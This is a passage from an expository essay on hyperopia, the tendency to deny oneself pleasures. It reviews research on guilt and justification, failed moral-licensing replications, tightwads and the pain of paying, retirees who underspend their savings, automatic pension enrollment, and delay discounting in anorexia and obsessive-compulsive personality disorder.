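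Even a questionnaire based on the Blocks' theory can fail to capture rigidity. Mo and colleagues tested Jack Block's 37-item scale on 1,823 students in Shanghai and cut it to 11 items. The items they dropped because answers correlated too weakly with the rest of the scale included "I keep out of trouble at all costs" and "My conduct is largely controlled by the customs of those about me". The seven remaining items on inhibition mostly concern caution and planning. Students who scored higher on these had somewhat higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.28) and slightly less depression (−0.16), but this shows only that careful planners tend to be well adjusted.

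If hyperopic people score highly on ordinary self-control questionnaires, they may be too few to lower the average much. Suppose each extra point of self-control goes with half a point more life satisfaction, roughly as in the lower range of Dou and colleagues' samples. Suppose also that 10% of the top scorers are hyperopic and one point less satisfied than the others. They would lower the top group's average by only 0.1, leaving it 0.4 above that of people one point lower in self-control. More than half of the top scorers would have to be hyperopic before their average fell below the lower group's. The surveys therefore make it unlikely that strong self-control usually leads to unhappiness, but it could easily harm a sizeable minority without the surveys showing it.

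## Guilt and the need to justify pleasure

If guilt causes hyperopia, people should accept a pleasure more readily when they have a good reason for it. Useful things are easy to justify, since groceries feed the family and an evening's work helps meet a deadline. The main reason to go out for a good dinner is to enjoy it, which can seem a weak justification to a spouse and even to oneself. A person might therefore value the dinner more and still choose the groceries.

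The marketing researcher Okada (2005), in *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, gives two reasons why pleasures are hard to justify. People feel guilty about them, partly because cultures that value hard work treat them as wasteful, and enjoyment is hard to quantify. Both problems should be worse when people also see a useful alternative, because the pleasure then looks unnecessary and choosing it means rejecting the useful option.

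### Pleasant and useful options side by side

Okada first looked at dessert orders in a restaurant on three successive Tuesdays. A rich cheesecake with Irish cream was ordered by 26 of 86 diners when the menu offered only that, and a low-fat cheesecake by 23 of 83 when it was the only one offered. On the night the menu offered both, 30 diners ordered the low-fat cheesecake, which ran out, and 18 ordered the rich one. Okada treats this only as an illustration, since people who like dessert may simply have preferred the lighter cake.

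In the more informative experiment that followed, eighty students answered questions about a $50 restaurant certificate and a $50 grocery certificate in four sessions, three weeks apart. They rated each certificate in a separate session and chose between the two in another. In the remaining session, they imagined that a friend was choosing for them and said which certificate they hoped the friend would pick.

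| Task | Restaurant | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, out of 18 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Chose it themselves | 44% | 56% |
| Hoped a friend would choose it for them | 59% | 41% |

The 56% is not significantly more than half, so the study does not show that most people choose groceries. But of the 47 students who rated the restaurant certificate higher, 19 chose the groceries, while only 3 of the 19 students who rated the groceries higher chose the restaurant. The ratings may have slightly favoured the restaurant, because the top of one scale was "the happiest I've been all year", which few people would say about groceries.

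Students who buy groceries every week might also have seen that certificate as good as cash, since it would free up money for anything else, including dinner. But that reason would apply just as much if a friend were choosing. The friend's involvement changed only who was responsible for the decision, so the difference between the last two rows is the best evidence that students wanted the dinner but did not want to have to justify it. The discomfort of parting with money cannot explain the result either, because no one had to pay. People also make more practical choices for themselves than for others, which *Hedonic products for you, utilitarian products for me* similarly attributes to the guilt they expect to feel.

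Later experiments contradict part of Okada's account. O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, ran ten online studies with hypothetical choices and two with real stakes, using pairs of everyday goods such as a chocolate bar and a pack of bin bags. Some participants chose between the two items, and others said how much they would pay for each. People leaned towards the pleasant item when choosing and towards the useful one when naming a price. Putting two items side by side is not enough to make people choose the useful one. *Promotional frames and consumer decision making*, a small study of T-shirts, found the opposite of Okada's pattern. The designer shirt did better in a set and the plain one did better alone, though the two comparisons involved only 17 and 18 people.

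O'Donnell proposes that people choose quickly by what feels good, whereas setting a price makes them consider whether something is a good use of money. When O'Donnell told people to deliberate before choosing, their choices moved closer to the pattern in the prices. Deliberation does not easily explain Okada's friend result, since the students had the same two options to think about. But O'Donnell also found that people hold standards about how they ought to spend money, and that the guilt they expected to feel helped predict what they would buy, even after accounting for how much they liked the product. Both sets of studies support the idea that some people turn down things they like because buying them seems wrong, but they offer different explanations of what brings that concern to mind.

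### Earning a treat

Many people accept hard work as an excuse for indulgence. In a 2002 article on loyalty schemes, Kivetz and Simonson varied how much customers had to do for a reward and let them choose between a luxury, such as a massage, and a necessity, such as grocery credit. The Wise Marketer, a trade publication, reports that 73% chose the luxury when the reward required 24 online purchases, a larger share than when it required less effort. Kivetz attributes this to people feeling entitled to a luxury they have earned.

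The extra purchases probably changed how people felt about choosing a massage over groceries, since the rewards themselves stayed the same. Guilt may not fully explain the change, because someone asked to make 24 purchases may think that only an exciting reward would make the scheme worth joining. But Kivetz and Simonson found that guilt about luxuries played an important part in which rewards people preferred.

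*Justification and Indulgence* adds that people also find a treat easier to justify if it does not use up their income. Okada argues that people would rather give up time for pleasures and money for useful things, because the value of an hour is vague enough to make spending it easier to excuse. O'Donnell's price results fit this, as does Okada's survey of 39 people who had just bought the same camera. Asked how far they would travel to save $50 on it, those who saw the camera as more of a pleasure would have travelled for 60.5 minutes on average, and the others for 52.5. But the correlation between seeing the camera as a pleasure and willingness to travel was weak, at 0.23, and could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

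People may find a purchase easier to justify if some of the money goes to a good cause. In *Donations to Charity as Purchase Incentives*, Strahilevitz and Myers (1998) compared how well promised donations helped sell frivolous products, such as a hot fudge sundae, and practical ones, such as laundry detergent. In two laboratory experiments and a field study, the donations worked better for the frivolous products. This would fit the idea that donations relieve guilt, since people don't need an excuse to buy detergent. But the warm feeling of giving may also simply go better with products bought for pleasure.

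Needing such excuses can leave people worse off. Suppose a massage is worth 12 to someone and costs 8, but they will book one only after a weekend of overtime, which they value at −6 on its own. They would gain 4 from the massage alone but lose 2 overall if they also work the overtime. They may seem to treat themselves regularly and still be worse off than if they had done neither.

### Good deeds as a licence

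Licensing is the idea that a good deed entitles people to behave less well, or treat themselves better, afterwards. It is broader than earning a treat, because the deed may be unrelated to the pleasure. *Giving Consumers License to Enjoy Luxury*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which the marketing researchers Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar asked some participants to imagine volunteering for a charity. Those participants were then more likely than the others to choose designer jeans over a vacuum cleaner.

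The effect in Khan and Dhar's original 2006 article was large. According to Gwiazda (2023), in *Does Induced Gratitude Reduce Moral Licensing Behavior?*, 57.4% of those who imagined volunteering chose the luxury, compared with 27.7% of the others. Gwiazda repeated the design online with 448 adults, who first chose either a volunteer position or a bedroom paint colour. Half had also written about something they were grateful for, which made no difference. With both halves combined, about 30% chose designer sunglasses over a vacuum cleaner after the volunteering question and 32% after the paint question. With that many people, an effect near 30 percentage points would have been obvious. Netík, Vaškovicová and colleagues (2022), in *Replication of Uzma Khan & Ravi Dhar (2006)*, also failed to reproduce the result.

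The wider research on licensing has similar problems. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a common sign that disappointing results have gone unpublished. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, took a random sample of the experiments that could run online and repeated them with two and a half times as many participants. Their main analysis covered 25 findings.

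| Effect of a good deed on later behaviour | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Worse behaviour or more indulgence (licensing) | 73% | 8% |
| Better behaviour (consistency) | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, both about dishonest or immoral behaviour, and one was only marginally significant. The sample also included a study in which people imagined volunteering and another in which only some people had an excuse for buying a treat, but neither produced a licensing effect. The second study matters more for hyperopia because it tested whether an excuse helps people to indulge at all.

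Licensing may depend on being observed, which would explain why online replications fail, since participants complete them alone. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which someone could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After a correction for unpublished results, the effect was about half a standard deviation when people were observed and almost exactly zero when they were not. The experiments differed in other ways too, so observation may not be the cause. A better test would randomly assign participants to do the same task in public or in private. *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was itself bad, and choosing a pair of sunglasses is not bad behaviour.

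If observation is the cause, good deeds mainly protect people from the disapproval of others and would do little for someone who feels guilty about spending an evening alone with a novel. In *The Licensing Effect Revisited*, Garvey and Bolton do report licensing with real food, and suggest that a treat may taste better after a healthy snack, depending on how hungry the person is. But this is one study in a field where most findings have failed to replicate.

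The claim that an unrelated good deed frees people to enjoy themselves in private therefore has little remaining support. There is better evidence that people give up some pleasures because they cannot justify them. It comes from Okada's students, O'Donnell's work on guilt, and the women who chose a spa treatment because they expected to spend cash on the rent. How strongly any particular excuse changes behaviour is much less certain.

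### Putting off enjoyment

People can often postpone a pleasure instead of refusing it outright. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), the marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people a certificate for a French pastry shop that was valid for either three weeks or two months. Those with two months were more confident that they would use it (68% against 50%), but only 6% did, compared with 31% of those with three weeks. Shu and Gneezy also found that new residents of a city tended to see fewer of its landmarks in a year than tourists saw in two weeks.

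The researchers attribute the delay to people overestimating how much free time they will have later. Guilt may not be a cause. A visit to a pastry shop takes some planning, and someone with ordinary present bias will put that off just as they put off a tax return. Others may forget to go, or not care much for pastry. The study does show that people can miss a pleasure they meant to have without deciding against it.

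Possessions can go unused in the same way. Jacqueline Rifkin and Jonah Berger (2021), in *How Nonconsumption Can Turn Ordinary Items into Perceived Treasures*, found that passing up a chance to use something makes it seem more special. Using it then requires a better occasion, which may be why the hyperopic couple could not open their wine even on their anniversary.

Each delay can be reasonable on its own. Suppose a day out with an old friend would be worth 10 on a free weekend but only 9 this weekend, because there is some work to finish, and each week's delay brings a 5% chance that the trip will never happen, because one of them moves away or falls ill. If next weekend really will be free, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than 9. But next weekend there is other work to finish, and the same reasoning applies again. After 20 such delays, the chance that the trip is still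 possible is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so even a perfect weekend at the end of them had an expected value of only 3.6 at the start, compared with 9 for going right away.

The person's mistake is believing that next weekend will be free. Anyone might believe this once, but 20 busy weekends should correct it. Present bias does not cause this mistake and would help here, because with β = 0.7 the promised trip would be worth only 0.7 × 9.5 = 6.65, and the person would go at once.

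Other losses appear only when refusals accumulate. Suppose an evening's work is worth 9 and dinner with a friend is worth 8, so cancelling one dinner to work gains 1. If the friend stops calling after 12 cancellations, and the friendship was worth 40, the person has given up 40 to gain 12. No single cancellation ended the friendship. Smokers often hear the same argument about cigarettes and lung disease, but people seldom apply it to overtime.

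A short deadline, like the three-week certificate, removes the option of postponing a pleasure indefinitely. So does a fixed date, such as opening the wine on the next birthday whatever else is going on. These are forms of precommitment and, like others, can be too inflexible, because the date may fall on a weekend when work cannot wait.

### Excuses and real obligations

The psychologists Jessie de Witt Huberts, Catharine Evers and Denise de Ridder interpret the research on justification in almost the opposite way. In *Because I Am Worth It* (2014), they argue that people often fail at self-control because they find reasons to allow a lapse, rather than because an impulse overwhelms them. In one of their earlier experiments, participants who believed they had worked more than others ate more snacks afterwards, although everyone had worked for the same length of time. A dieter who says "I've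 earned this" after a hard day may be justifying a treat in the same way that Kivetz and Simonson's customers justified their massages.

On this reading, the need to justify pleasure usefully restrains people, and excuses let them get around it. Okada's friend result is then weaker evidence, because wanting someone else to take responsibility for a pleasure does not show that the pleasure is good for you. A dieter might well hope that a friend would order the cake for them, and a smoker might welcome a cigarette they did not have to buy. Okada's case is more convincing because a restaurant meal does no obvious harm, but that is a judgement about the meal, not a finding from the students' answers. The failed replications also weaken this reading, since excuses that rarely change behaviour cannot cause many lapses.

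Not every indulgence with an excuse is a lapse. *Hedonic Consumption in Times of Stress* (Balleyer and Fennis, 2022) reports an experiment in which 237 people did mental arithmetic, some under time pressure, and then chose between a video of baby animals and a wildlife documentary. Among those under pressure, less impulsive people were more inclined to watch the baby animals. In a companion experiment with 442 people, an amusing video made participants worse at a test of impulse control if they had been relaxed beforehand, but not if they had been under stress. Stress may sometimes be a good reason to take a break, although a three-minute animal video is only a mild indulgence.

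Whether guilt is useful depends on how proportionate it is to the harm. Suppose guilt acts as Thaler's tax on pleasure, and someone with β = 0.7 is offered a treat that gives 10 units of pleasure now and does 12 units of harm later. They count the harm as only 8.4, so without guilt they will take the treat and be worse off. Guilt of 3 units lowers the pleasure to 7, and they rightly refuse. With the same guilt, they would still rightly accept a treat that does only 4 units of harm, which they count as 2.8. Guilt of 8 units would make them refuse both treats, even though the second would have left them better off.

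Some guilt concerns what people owe to others, and they cannot dismiss it by weighing the benefits and drawbacks to themselves. A father who spends the money for his daughter's school trip on a massage should feel bad, however much he enjoyed it. His guilt is about a specific wrong that he can try to put right, for example by paying for the trip out of next month's wages.

A practical test is therefore to ask what the pleasure would harm, and whether the guilt eases once that harm is ruled out. The woman who expected her $85 to go on the rent had a good reason to refuse a massage if the rent was short. If the rent was already paid and she still felt she should not go, her guilt no longer had a good reason behind it. A person who then worries about the car, and then the roof, should check whether those bills are real, because sometimes they are. Someone with enough savings to cover all three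 can book the massage, and should probably do so rather than look for another reason to refuse.

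## Tightwads and people who underspend

Some people can afford an $80 massage and would feel no guilt about having one, but cannot bring themselves to pay for it. The discomfort of parting with money, which researchers call the pain of paying, stops them. They might happily go if the massage were a gift.

### The pain of paying

In standard economics, the only cost of a purchase is whatever else the money could have bought. Prelec and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Red and the Black*, argued that people also feel an immediate discomfort when they pay, which can spoil their enjoyment of what they are paying for. A taxi passenger, for example, enjoys the ride less because the meter is ticking.

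This discomfort can be useful. Rick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people considered buying a video for $14.99. Fewer wanted it when the alternative was worded as "keep the $14.99 for other purchases" instead of "do not buy", so many people apparently don't think about other uses for their money unless reminded. The pain of paying makes restraint easier for them, because they only have to compare it with the pleasure of buying.

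The pain of paying can also be out of proportion to what else the money could buy. Suppose the money for a dinner could instead buy pleasures worth 8 next month, so the dinner is a good choice only if it is worth more than 8. Someone guided by the pain of paying goes if the dinner is worth more than the pain. If the pain is 8, they choose correctly without thinking about next month. If it is 3, they will pay for a dinner worth only 5, and if it is 14, they will turn down one worth 12. Rick and colleagues call people who feel too little pain spendthrifts and people who feel too much tightwads.

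Brain scans offer some support for the theory. In a 2007 experiment by Rick, Loewenstein and others, the insula, which also responds to disgusting smells and unfair offers, was more active when people saw the price of a product they then chose not to buy. But they may have disliked the price because they had already decided the product wasn't worth it, so the scans do not show that discomfort stopped them from buying.

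The pain of paying differs from guilt about pleasure because it depends on who pays and when. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *The pains and pleasures of pricing* compare the most expensive dinner you have ever paid for with the same dinner on an expense account. A tightwad should enjoy the second dinner much more, while someone who feels guilty about luxury may be uneasy at both. Paying for a holiday months in advance should also help a tightwad, because it will feel almost free by the time they leave. But Prelec and Loewenstein point out that people need to be aware of what their pleasures cost. Losing some of that awareness is probably safe for a tightwad but risky for a spendthrift.

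*The Red and the Black* also predicts that people will be slower to pay off a sofa than a hotel stay, because they can still look forward to using the sofa, which offsets the pain of paying for it. *The red, the black, and the plastic* tested this with data from 1.8 million credit card accounts. Cardholders were 10 percentage points more likely to repay debts for short-lived purchases than for durable ones. If the theory is right, tightwads should find dinners and holidays especially hard to pay for.

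People may also hold back when there is nothing to pay. In a 2003 survey that Rick and colleagues cite, clients of a pension provider imagined having ten certificates for fancy dinners, valid for two years. Some expected to use more in the first year than they ideally would, but a larger number expected to use fewer. The dinners were free, so hyperopia must have causes other than the pain of paying.

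### Tightwads and frugal people

Rick and colleagues measured how common tightwads are using four questions about the difference between how people spend and how they would like to spend. The questions came from an earlier questionnaire that Prelec and Loewenstein had helped to develop. Of 13,327 respondents, 24% were tightwads, 15% were spendthrifts and 60% were "unconflicted", meaning that they spent roughly what they wanted to. These shares depend on the researchers' choice of cutoffs, which divided the range of possible scores into three roughly equal parts.

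The figures also depend on who answered the survey. More than three quarters of respondents were *New York Times* readers who had followed a link from a column about the research. Tightwads outnumbered spendthrifts by 36% to 6% among readers of a Canadian newspaper, but spendthrifts were more common among viewers of a Philadelphia news programme, by 29% to 19%. The survey shows that tightwads are not rare, but it does not establish their share of the population.

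Being a tightwad seems to be a lasting trait. When people retook the questionnaire that measures it within six months, their two scores correlated at 0.83, and after more than a year the correlation was still 0.72. Tightwads and spendthrifts had similar incomes, but among people with credit cards, 20% of tightwads carried credit card debt, compared with 60% of spendthrifts.

Tightwads scored slightly higher than spendthrifts on trait self-control and were only slightly more patient. Rick and colleagues suggest that tightwads have trouble because they cannot suspend their self-control when that would do them good, rather than because it is unusually strong.

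Frugal people also spend little, but for a different reason. Rick and colleagues asked some participants whether they found spending painful and saving pleasurable. After controlling for both tightwadism and frugality, only tightwadism predicted pain and only frugality predicted pleasure. The two feelings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so tightwads do not seem to dislike spending because they love saving. A frugal person who enjoys saving is doing what they want and has no reason to change.

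Tightwads, by contrast, would like to spend more. In later work, Rick and colleagues found that tightwads were less happy than unconflicted people, despite having plenty of money in the bank. They also found that tightwads and spendthrifts often marry each other. A spendthrift may get a tightwad to take a holiday, but the couple may also argue about what it costs.

### Making a price hurt less

If the pain of paying stops tightwads from spending, they should respond more than other people when paying is made less painful. Rick and colleagues tested this in two experiments with hypothetical purchases. In the first, 538 students imagined receiving a free DVD box set and decided whether to pay for overnight delivery instead of waiting four weeks. Some read that delivery cost "a $5 fee" and others "a small $5 fee". In the second, 1,087 people considered buying a $100 massage, either for pleasure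 or because a doctor had recommended it for back pain.

| Share willing to pay | $5 fee | "Small" $5 fee | Massage for pleasure | Massage for back pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightwads | 8% | 28% | 23% | 69% |
| Unconflicted | 26% | 28% | 38% | 73% |
| Spendthrifts | 39% | 37% | 49% | 78% |

Calling the $5 fee for overnight delivery "small" more than tripled the share of tightwads who would pay it and made almost no difference to anyone else. But only 38 tightwads saw the fee described without that word, and three of them agreed to pay it. If two more had agreed, the difference among tightwads would no longer have been statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that tightwads may have taken the word as a sign that $5 was cheap for overnight delivery.

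The massage experiment was larger, and participants rated the medical massage as less painful to pay for (3.9 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). But the medical massage would also do them more good, so the experiment varied the benefit as well as the pain, and tightwads may simply care more than others about whether a purchase is useful. Together, the experiments suggest that tightwads often refuse things they would buy if the cost felt different, although neither shows that they would be glad they had bought them.

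### How slowly retirees spend

Tightwads may find it hard to start spending their savings when they retire. Among the 187 people over 70 in Rick and colleagues' survey, tightwads outnumbered spendthrifts by 49 to 9. These respondents may have become tighter with age, or their generation may always have been careful with money.

In *Asset Decumulation in Retirement* (2025), Bavafa, Mukherjee and Welch studied retirees' savings between 1995 and 2020 using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. At 72, the median retiree still had about 68% of their age-65 wealth, and 40% of retirees had more than they had at 65.

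The first figure means the median retiree was spending at a reasonable pace. Someone who spread their savings evenly over the 25 years from 65 to 90 would still have 72% of them at 72, or about 79% if the savings earned 3% a year after inflation. The 40% whose wealth grew are harder to explain, though rising share prices may account for some of them.

*Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings* (Blanchett and Finke, 2025) estimated how much older households with at least $100,000 in financial assets spent from each source of money. Couples aged 65 spent only about 2% of their savings a year, although a common rule of thumb is that 4% is safe for a 30-year retirement. For a couple with $500,000 in savings, that is $10,000 a year instead of $20,000. Single people of the same age spent between 3% and 4%. But households spent about 80% of their lifetime income, which includes state pensions,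 company pensions and annuities (contracts that pay an income for life in return for a lump sum).

These estimates do not account for tax, so they overstate how much households had available to spend. The institute that published the research promotes lifetime income, and Blanchett works for an arm of Prudential, which sells annuities.

Financial companies have also sponsored surveys in which many retirees admit to holding back on spending. In a 2026 survey for the insurer Allianz Life, 39% of retirees were reluctant to spend because they wanted to preserve their savings (PLANADVISER, 2026), and 32% said it had felt wrong to start drawing on money they had spent decades saving (24/7 Wall St., *The Savings Habit That Won't Shut Off*, 2026). In another survey, reported in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Why won't retirees spend the money they spent 40 years saving?*, 38% had spent less than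 they wanted to protect their savings. These people resemble tightwads, but they may have had good reasons to be cautious, and 56% of those surveyed feared running out of money.

### Good reasons to keep savings

One good reason for retirees to spend less is that they do not know how long they will live. Suppose a retiree has $300,000 that earns no interest and is equally likely to live another 20 years or another 30. To be sure of not running out, they can spend only $10,000 a year. If many such retirees each use their $300,000 to buy an annuity, the company selling it can expect them to live 25 more years on average. Ignoring its costs, it could pay each of them $12,000 a year for life, because those who die sooner leave money for the others. A retiree with an annuity can therefore spend 20% more than one without, even if neither finds spending painful.

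This may partly explain why people with guaranteed income spend more. In an earlier paper, *Guaranteed Income*, Blanchett and Finke estimated that investments lead to only about half as much extra spending as guaranteed income of the same value. They concluded that rational caution and reluctance to spend savings probably both contribute to the difference.

Couples seem to hold back more than uncertainty about lifespan can explain. Blanchett and Finke (2025) estimate that converting savings into annuities would let couples spend about twice as much from that money, and single people about a third more. But couples also have more people to provide for. In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) estimate that most retired households save more for medical expenses than for bequests, while couples and richer households save more for bequests.

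Retired couples may eventually need their savings themselves. De Nardi, French and Jones (2015), in *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement*, found that a couple's assets drop sharply when one partner dies, largely because of medical bills, and that much of their original wealth is gone by the time the second dies. A couple who seem to be hoarding money at 75 may therefore just be saving in case of illness, as a 50-year-old might.

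Their model cannot easily rule out reluctance to spend as a reason for saving. In the model, people save because they might live a long time or have medical expenses, and because they want to leave money to others. If some people save only because spending hurts, their savings will be counted under one of these motives. Blanchett and Finke cite a 2016 study in which only 25% of retirees named leaving a bequest as an explicit aim. Others may want to leave something but not think of it as a goal, or may die with money they never got round to spending.

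### Evidence of reluctance to spend

Data from Iceland help separate reluctance to spend from fear of medical bills, because Icelanders have comprehensive public healthcare. The economists Arna Olafsson and Michaela Pagel used records from a personal finance app to follow people for ten years around the time they retired. According to the Pension Research Council's *Do People Save Enough For Retirement?*, people saved 28% more and cut their overdraft debt by 55% after retiring. In *The Retirement-Consumption Puzzle* (2018), Olafsson and Pagel argue that a rational person would instead save before their income falls and spend the savings afterwards.

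These people were not necessarily spending too little after they retired. Overdrafts are expensive, and paying one off is usually sensible at any age. Olafsson and Pagel (2024) add that many households reach retirement with barely any savings and a lot of consumer debt. Such households probably spent too much earlier, so their new thrift may correct for present bias rather than reflect hyperopia.

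Studies that change only how the money is described provide better evidence. Blanchett and Finke cite a 2008 study in which 21% of people preferred an annuity when the researchers described retirement savings as accumulated wealth, compared with 72% when the researchers described the savings as income. The annuity protected people equally well against outliving their savings in both cases, and those who mainly wanted to leave money to their children should have had the same reason to refuse it.

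American law creates a similar change of label by requiring people above a certain age to withdraw a minimum amount each year from tax-deferred retirement accounts, though they do not have to spend it. Blanchett and Finke estimate that couples spent 2.0% of these accounts a year at 65 and 3.8% at 80. For their other savings, the share rose only from 2.1% to 3.3%. A withdrawal may feel like income and so be easier to spend. However, the difference between the two increases is small, and the estimates for individual ages vary widely.

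Savers who treat their savings as untouchable may be following one of Ainslie's personal rules. With a rule like "never touch the savings", it is easy to tell when they have broken it, and the rule may keep a 40-year-old from spending their pension on a car. At 80, the same rule can stop them from spending the money on the retirement they saved it for. A guaranteed income lets them spend without breaking the rule.

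Other findings fit this account less well. The Center for Retirement Research's *Can We Predict Boomers' Drawdown Behavior from Earlier Cohorts?* estimates that a household retiring with $200,000 and a traditional company pension will have $28,000 more left at 70 than a similar household without one. Blanchett and Finke found almost the reverse among couples in their late sixties with $100,000 to $500,000 in assets. Those with over $50,000 a year in lifetime income spent 6.0% of their tax-deferred savings annually, compared with 2.7% for those with $25,000 to $35,000. A pension may encourage some people to spend their savings and leave others with no need to.

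Bavafa and colleagues also found that people who understood finance better tended to spend their savings more slowly. Confusion is therefore less likely to be the main reason for slow spending, though these people also start retirement with more money. Some retirees may want less as they age. *How Spending Evolves in Retirement* (2026) found that even fairly well-off retirees typically reduce their spending over time, which suggests that many choose to.

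The evidence suggests that some retirees would spend more if the same money arrived as income, though it does not show that most retirees spend too little. Those who would spend more might consider an annuity or a regular monthly transfer from savings. A transfer is easier to reverse than an annuity, which matters if they later need care.

### Saving too early

Some people save for too long because they are reluctant to spend, but employers and governments may also push people to start saving too soon. Many American employers automatically enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The usual justification is that young people who don't save are making a mistake, probably because of present bias.

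Scott, Shoven and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automatic Enrollment Consistent with a Life Cycle Model?*, questioned this using a model in which people have no present bias and try to avoid large changes in their standard of living. In the model, a typical male graduate starts work at 25 on 42% of his peak pay and cannot borrow against his future pay. Saving for retirement at that age would mean giving up money when he is relatively poor to have more when he is better off.

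The model assumes the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of what a person already spends. Someone who spends twice as much at 45 as at 25 would therefore get 2³ = 8 times as much satisfaction from an extra dollar at 25 as at 45. Employers typically add 50 cents for each dollar a worker contributes, up to a limit, which is far too little to make up for this difference. The table shows the best age to start saving under different assumptions.

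| Pay over a career | Return after inflation | With employer's contribution | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3% | 25 | 25 |
| Flat | 0% | 30 | 38 |
| Rising | 3% | 37 | 40 |
| Rising | 0% | 41 | 44 |

If his pay is rising and savings earn no real return, a worker in his mid-twenties should join a retirement plan only if his employer adds more than $10 for each dollar he saves. If he could borrow up to a year's pay, the employer would still have to add over $4. Low-paid workers may have a different reason to save less: the state pension will replace a large share of their wages. Enrolling them automatically could leave them short of money now in order to fund a retirement that is already fairly well covered.

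The model leaves out several reasons to start earlier. Workers may want savings in case they lose their job, although money locked in a pension is little help then. They may also want to save before they have children, or to get into the habit. The model assumes zero real returns, which was realistic when the paper was written, but higher returns lower the starting age. A more basic problem is that the model's worker reliably starts saving at 41. A real worker with β = 0.7 may plan to start then but keep putting it off, in which case enrolling him at 25 could leave him better off even though it is too early.

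That problem is less serious if people catch up later. The economist Choukhmane built a model that accurately predicted saving in 86 other American workplace plans and in British data. In the model, workers whose employers don't enrol them automatically can compensate by contributing more later. Automatic enrolment improves welfare in this model if the policymaker is more patient than the workers or cares more about people on low incomes. The first condition comes close to assuming that workers should save more, since the policymaker's greater patience may not reflect the workers' considered interests.

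Thaler has said there is "no coherent argument against" state-run automatic plans. Sita Slavov, one of Scott's co-authors, disagreed in RealClearPolicy's *Second Thoughts on Automatic-Enrollment Retirement Plans* (2022), arguing that many young people have more pressing needs. Yet Thaler's Save More Tomorrow scheme avoids much of the problem, because people contribute more only when their pay goes up. An employer could go further and leave a worker's contributions at zero until their pay has risen by an agreed amount, and an AI assistant giving advice on saving could suggest the same. This would suit a graduate who expects steady pay rises better than a low-paid worker who expects none, and neither should wait if they have good reason to think they will never start.

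## Overcontrol in anorexia and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder

Tightwads know that they spend less than they would like to, but some people whose self-restraint does them much more harm see nothing to change. Clinicians use the term "overcontrol" for inhibition and rule-following so rigid that they do damage. Anorexia and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder are standard examples.

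People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat and become dangerously underweight. According to *Strengthened Default Mode Network Activation During Delay Discounting in Adolescents*, they also intensely fear gaining weight and have a disturbed body image, and the illness has the highest death rate of any psychiatric disorder.

People with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder are perfectionist, rigid and preoccupied with control. The condition differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts keep intruding. Someone with OCD may check a lock ten times because they cannot shake off the thought of a burglar, whereas someone with the personality disorder may spend a weekend rewriting a good report because they believe it should be perfect.

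The psychiatrist Hilde Bruch wrote in the 1970s of the "iron determination" of people with anorexia, and many clinicians have since described the illness as an excess of self-control. Because unusual choices about food are part of the illness, researchers have tested this idea with choices about money, to look for a more general willingness to wait.

### Waiting for money

In a typical test, a person makes many choices like one between $24 today and $36 in four weeks. Researchers then estimate how quickly money loses value for that person as the delay grows, often with the formula

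value now = A / (1 + k × D)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in weeks and k is the person's discount rate. Someone with k = 0.15 values the later $36 at 36/1.6 = $22.50, so they take the $24. Someone with k = 0.10 values it at 36/1.4 = $25.71, so they wait.

Steinglass, Figner and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Capacity to Delay Reward in Anorexia Nervosa*, compared 36 underweight patients with 28 healthy people. The patients discounted later money less, by a little over half a standard deviation judging from the reported statistics. The difference was clearest in patients with the restricting subtype of anorexia.

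Three years later, some of the same researchers tested whether this patience outlasts the illness. In *On weight and waiting*, Decker, Figner and Steinglass (2015) gave the task to 59 patients within a week of their admission to hospital and to 39 healthy people, and paid everyone according to one of their choices. They expected this patience to persist after treatment. On admission, the patients discounted less than the healthy group, but the 37 who repeated the task after regaining weight no longer differed from the healthy group. The healthy group's discount rates did not change, so practice does not explain the result.

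The patients chose similarly whether the reward was cash or a gift card, and those with longer left in hospital were no more willing to wait than those about to leave. This suggests that they weren't waiting simply because cash is less useful in hospital. Their unusual patience may be an effect of being ill or undernourished, rather than a lasting trait that led to the illness.

The main evidence on obsessive-compulsive personality disorder comes from *Capacity to delay reward differentiates obsessive-compulsive disorder and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder* (Pinto, Steinglass and colleagues, 2014), which compared four groups of 25 people who had the personality disorder, OCD, both or neither. Both groups with the personality disorder discounted later money less than the healthy group and the group with OCD alone. Lower discounting was also associated with perfectionism and rigidity.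 By contrast, *Multidimensional Measures of Impulsivity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Sohn, Kang and colleagues, 2014) found that 80 people with OCD discounted more steeply than 76 healthy people.

Pinto and colleagues' result comes from 50 people with the personality disorder. Researchers have studied anorexia much more, with mixed results. *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* (Brown, Nuñez and Wierenga, 2024) reviewed ten studies of acutely ill people. Five found that patients discounted delayed rewards less than healthy people did, and five found no difference. In four of the five that found no difference, participants averaged about 16 years old, so unusual patience may appear only in older patients. Another review, *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa*, also suggests age as an explanation. But the results also differ by laboratory. Steinglass,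 in New York, worked on at least three of the studies that found a difference, while a group in Dresden has repeatedly found none.

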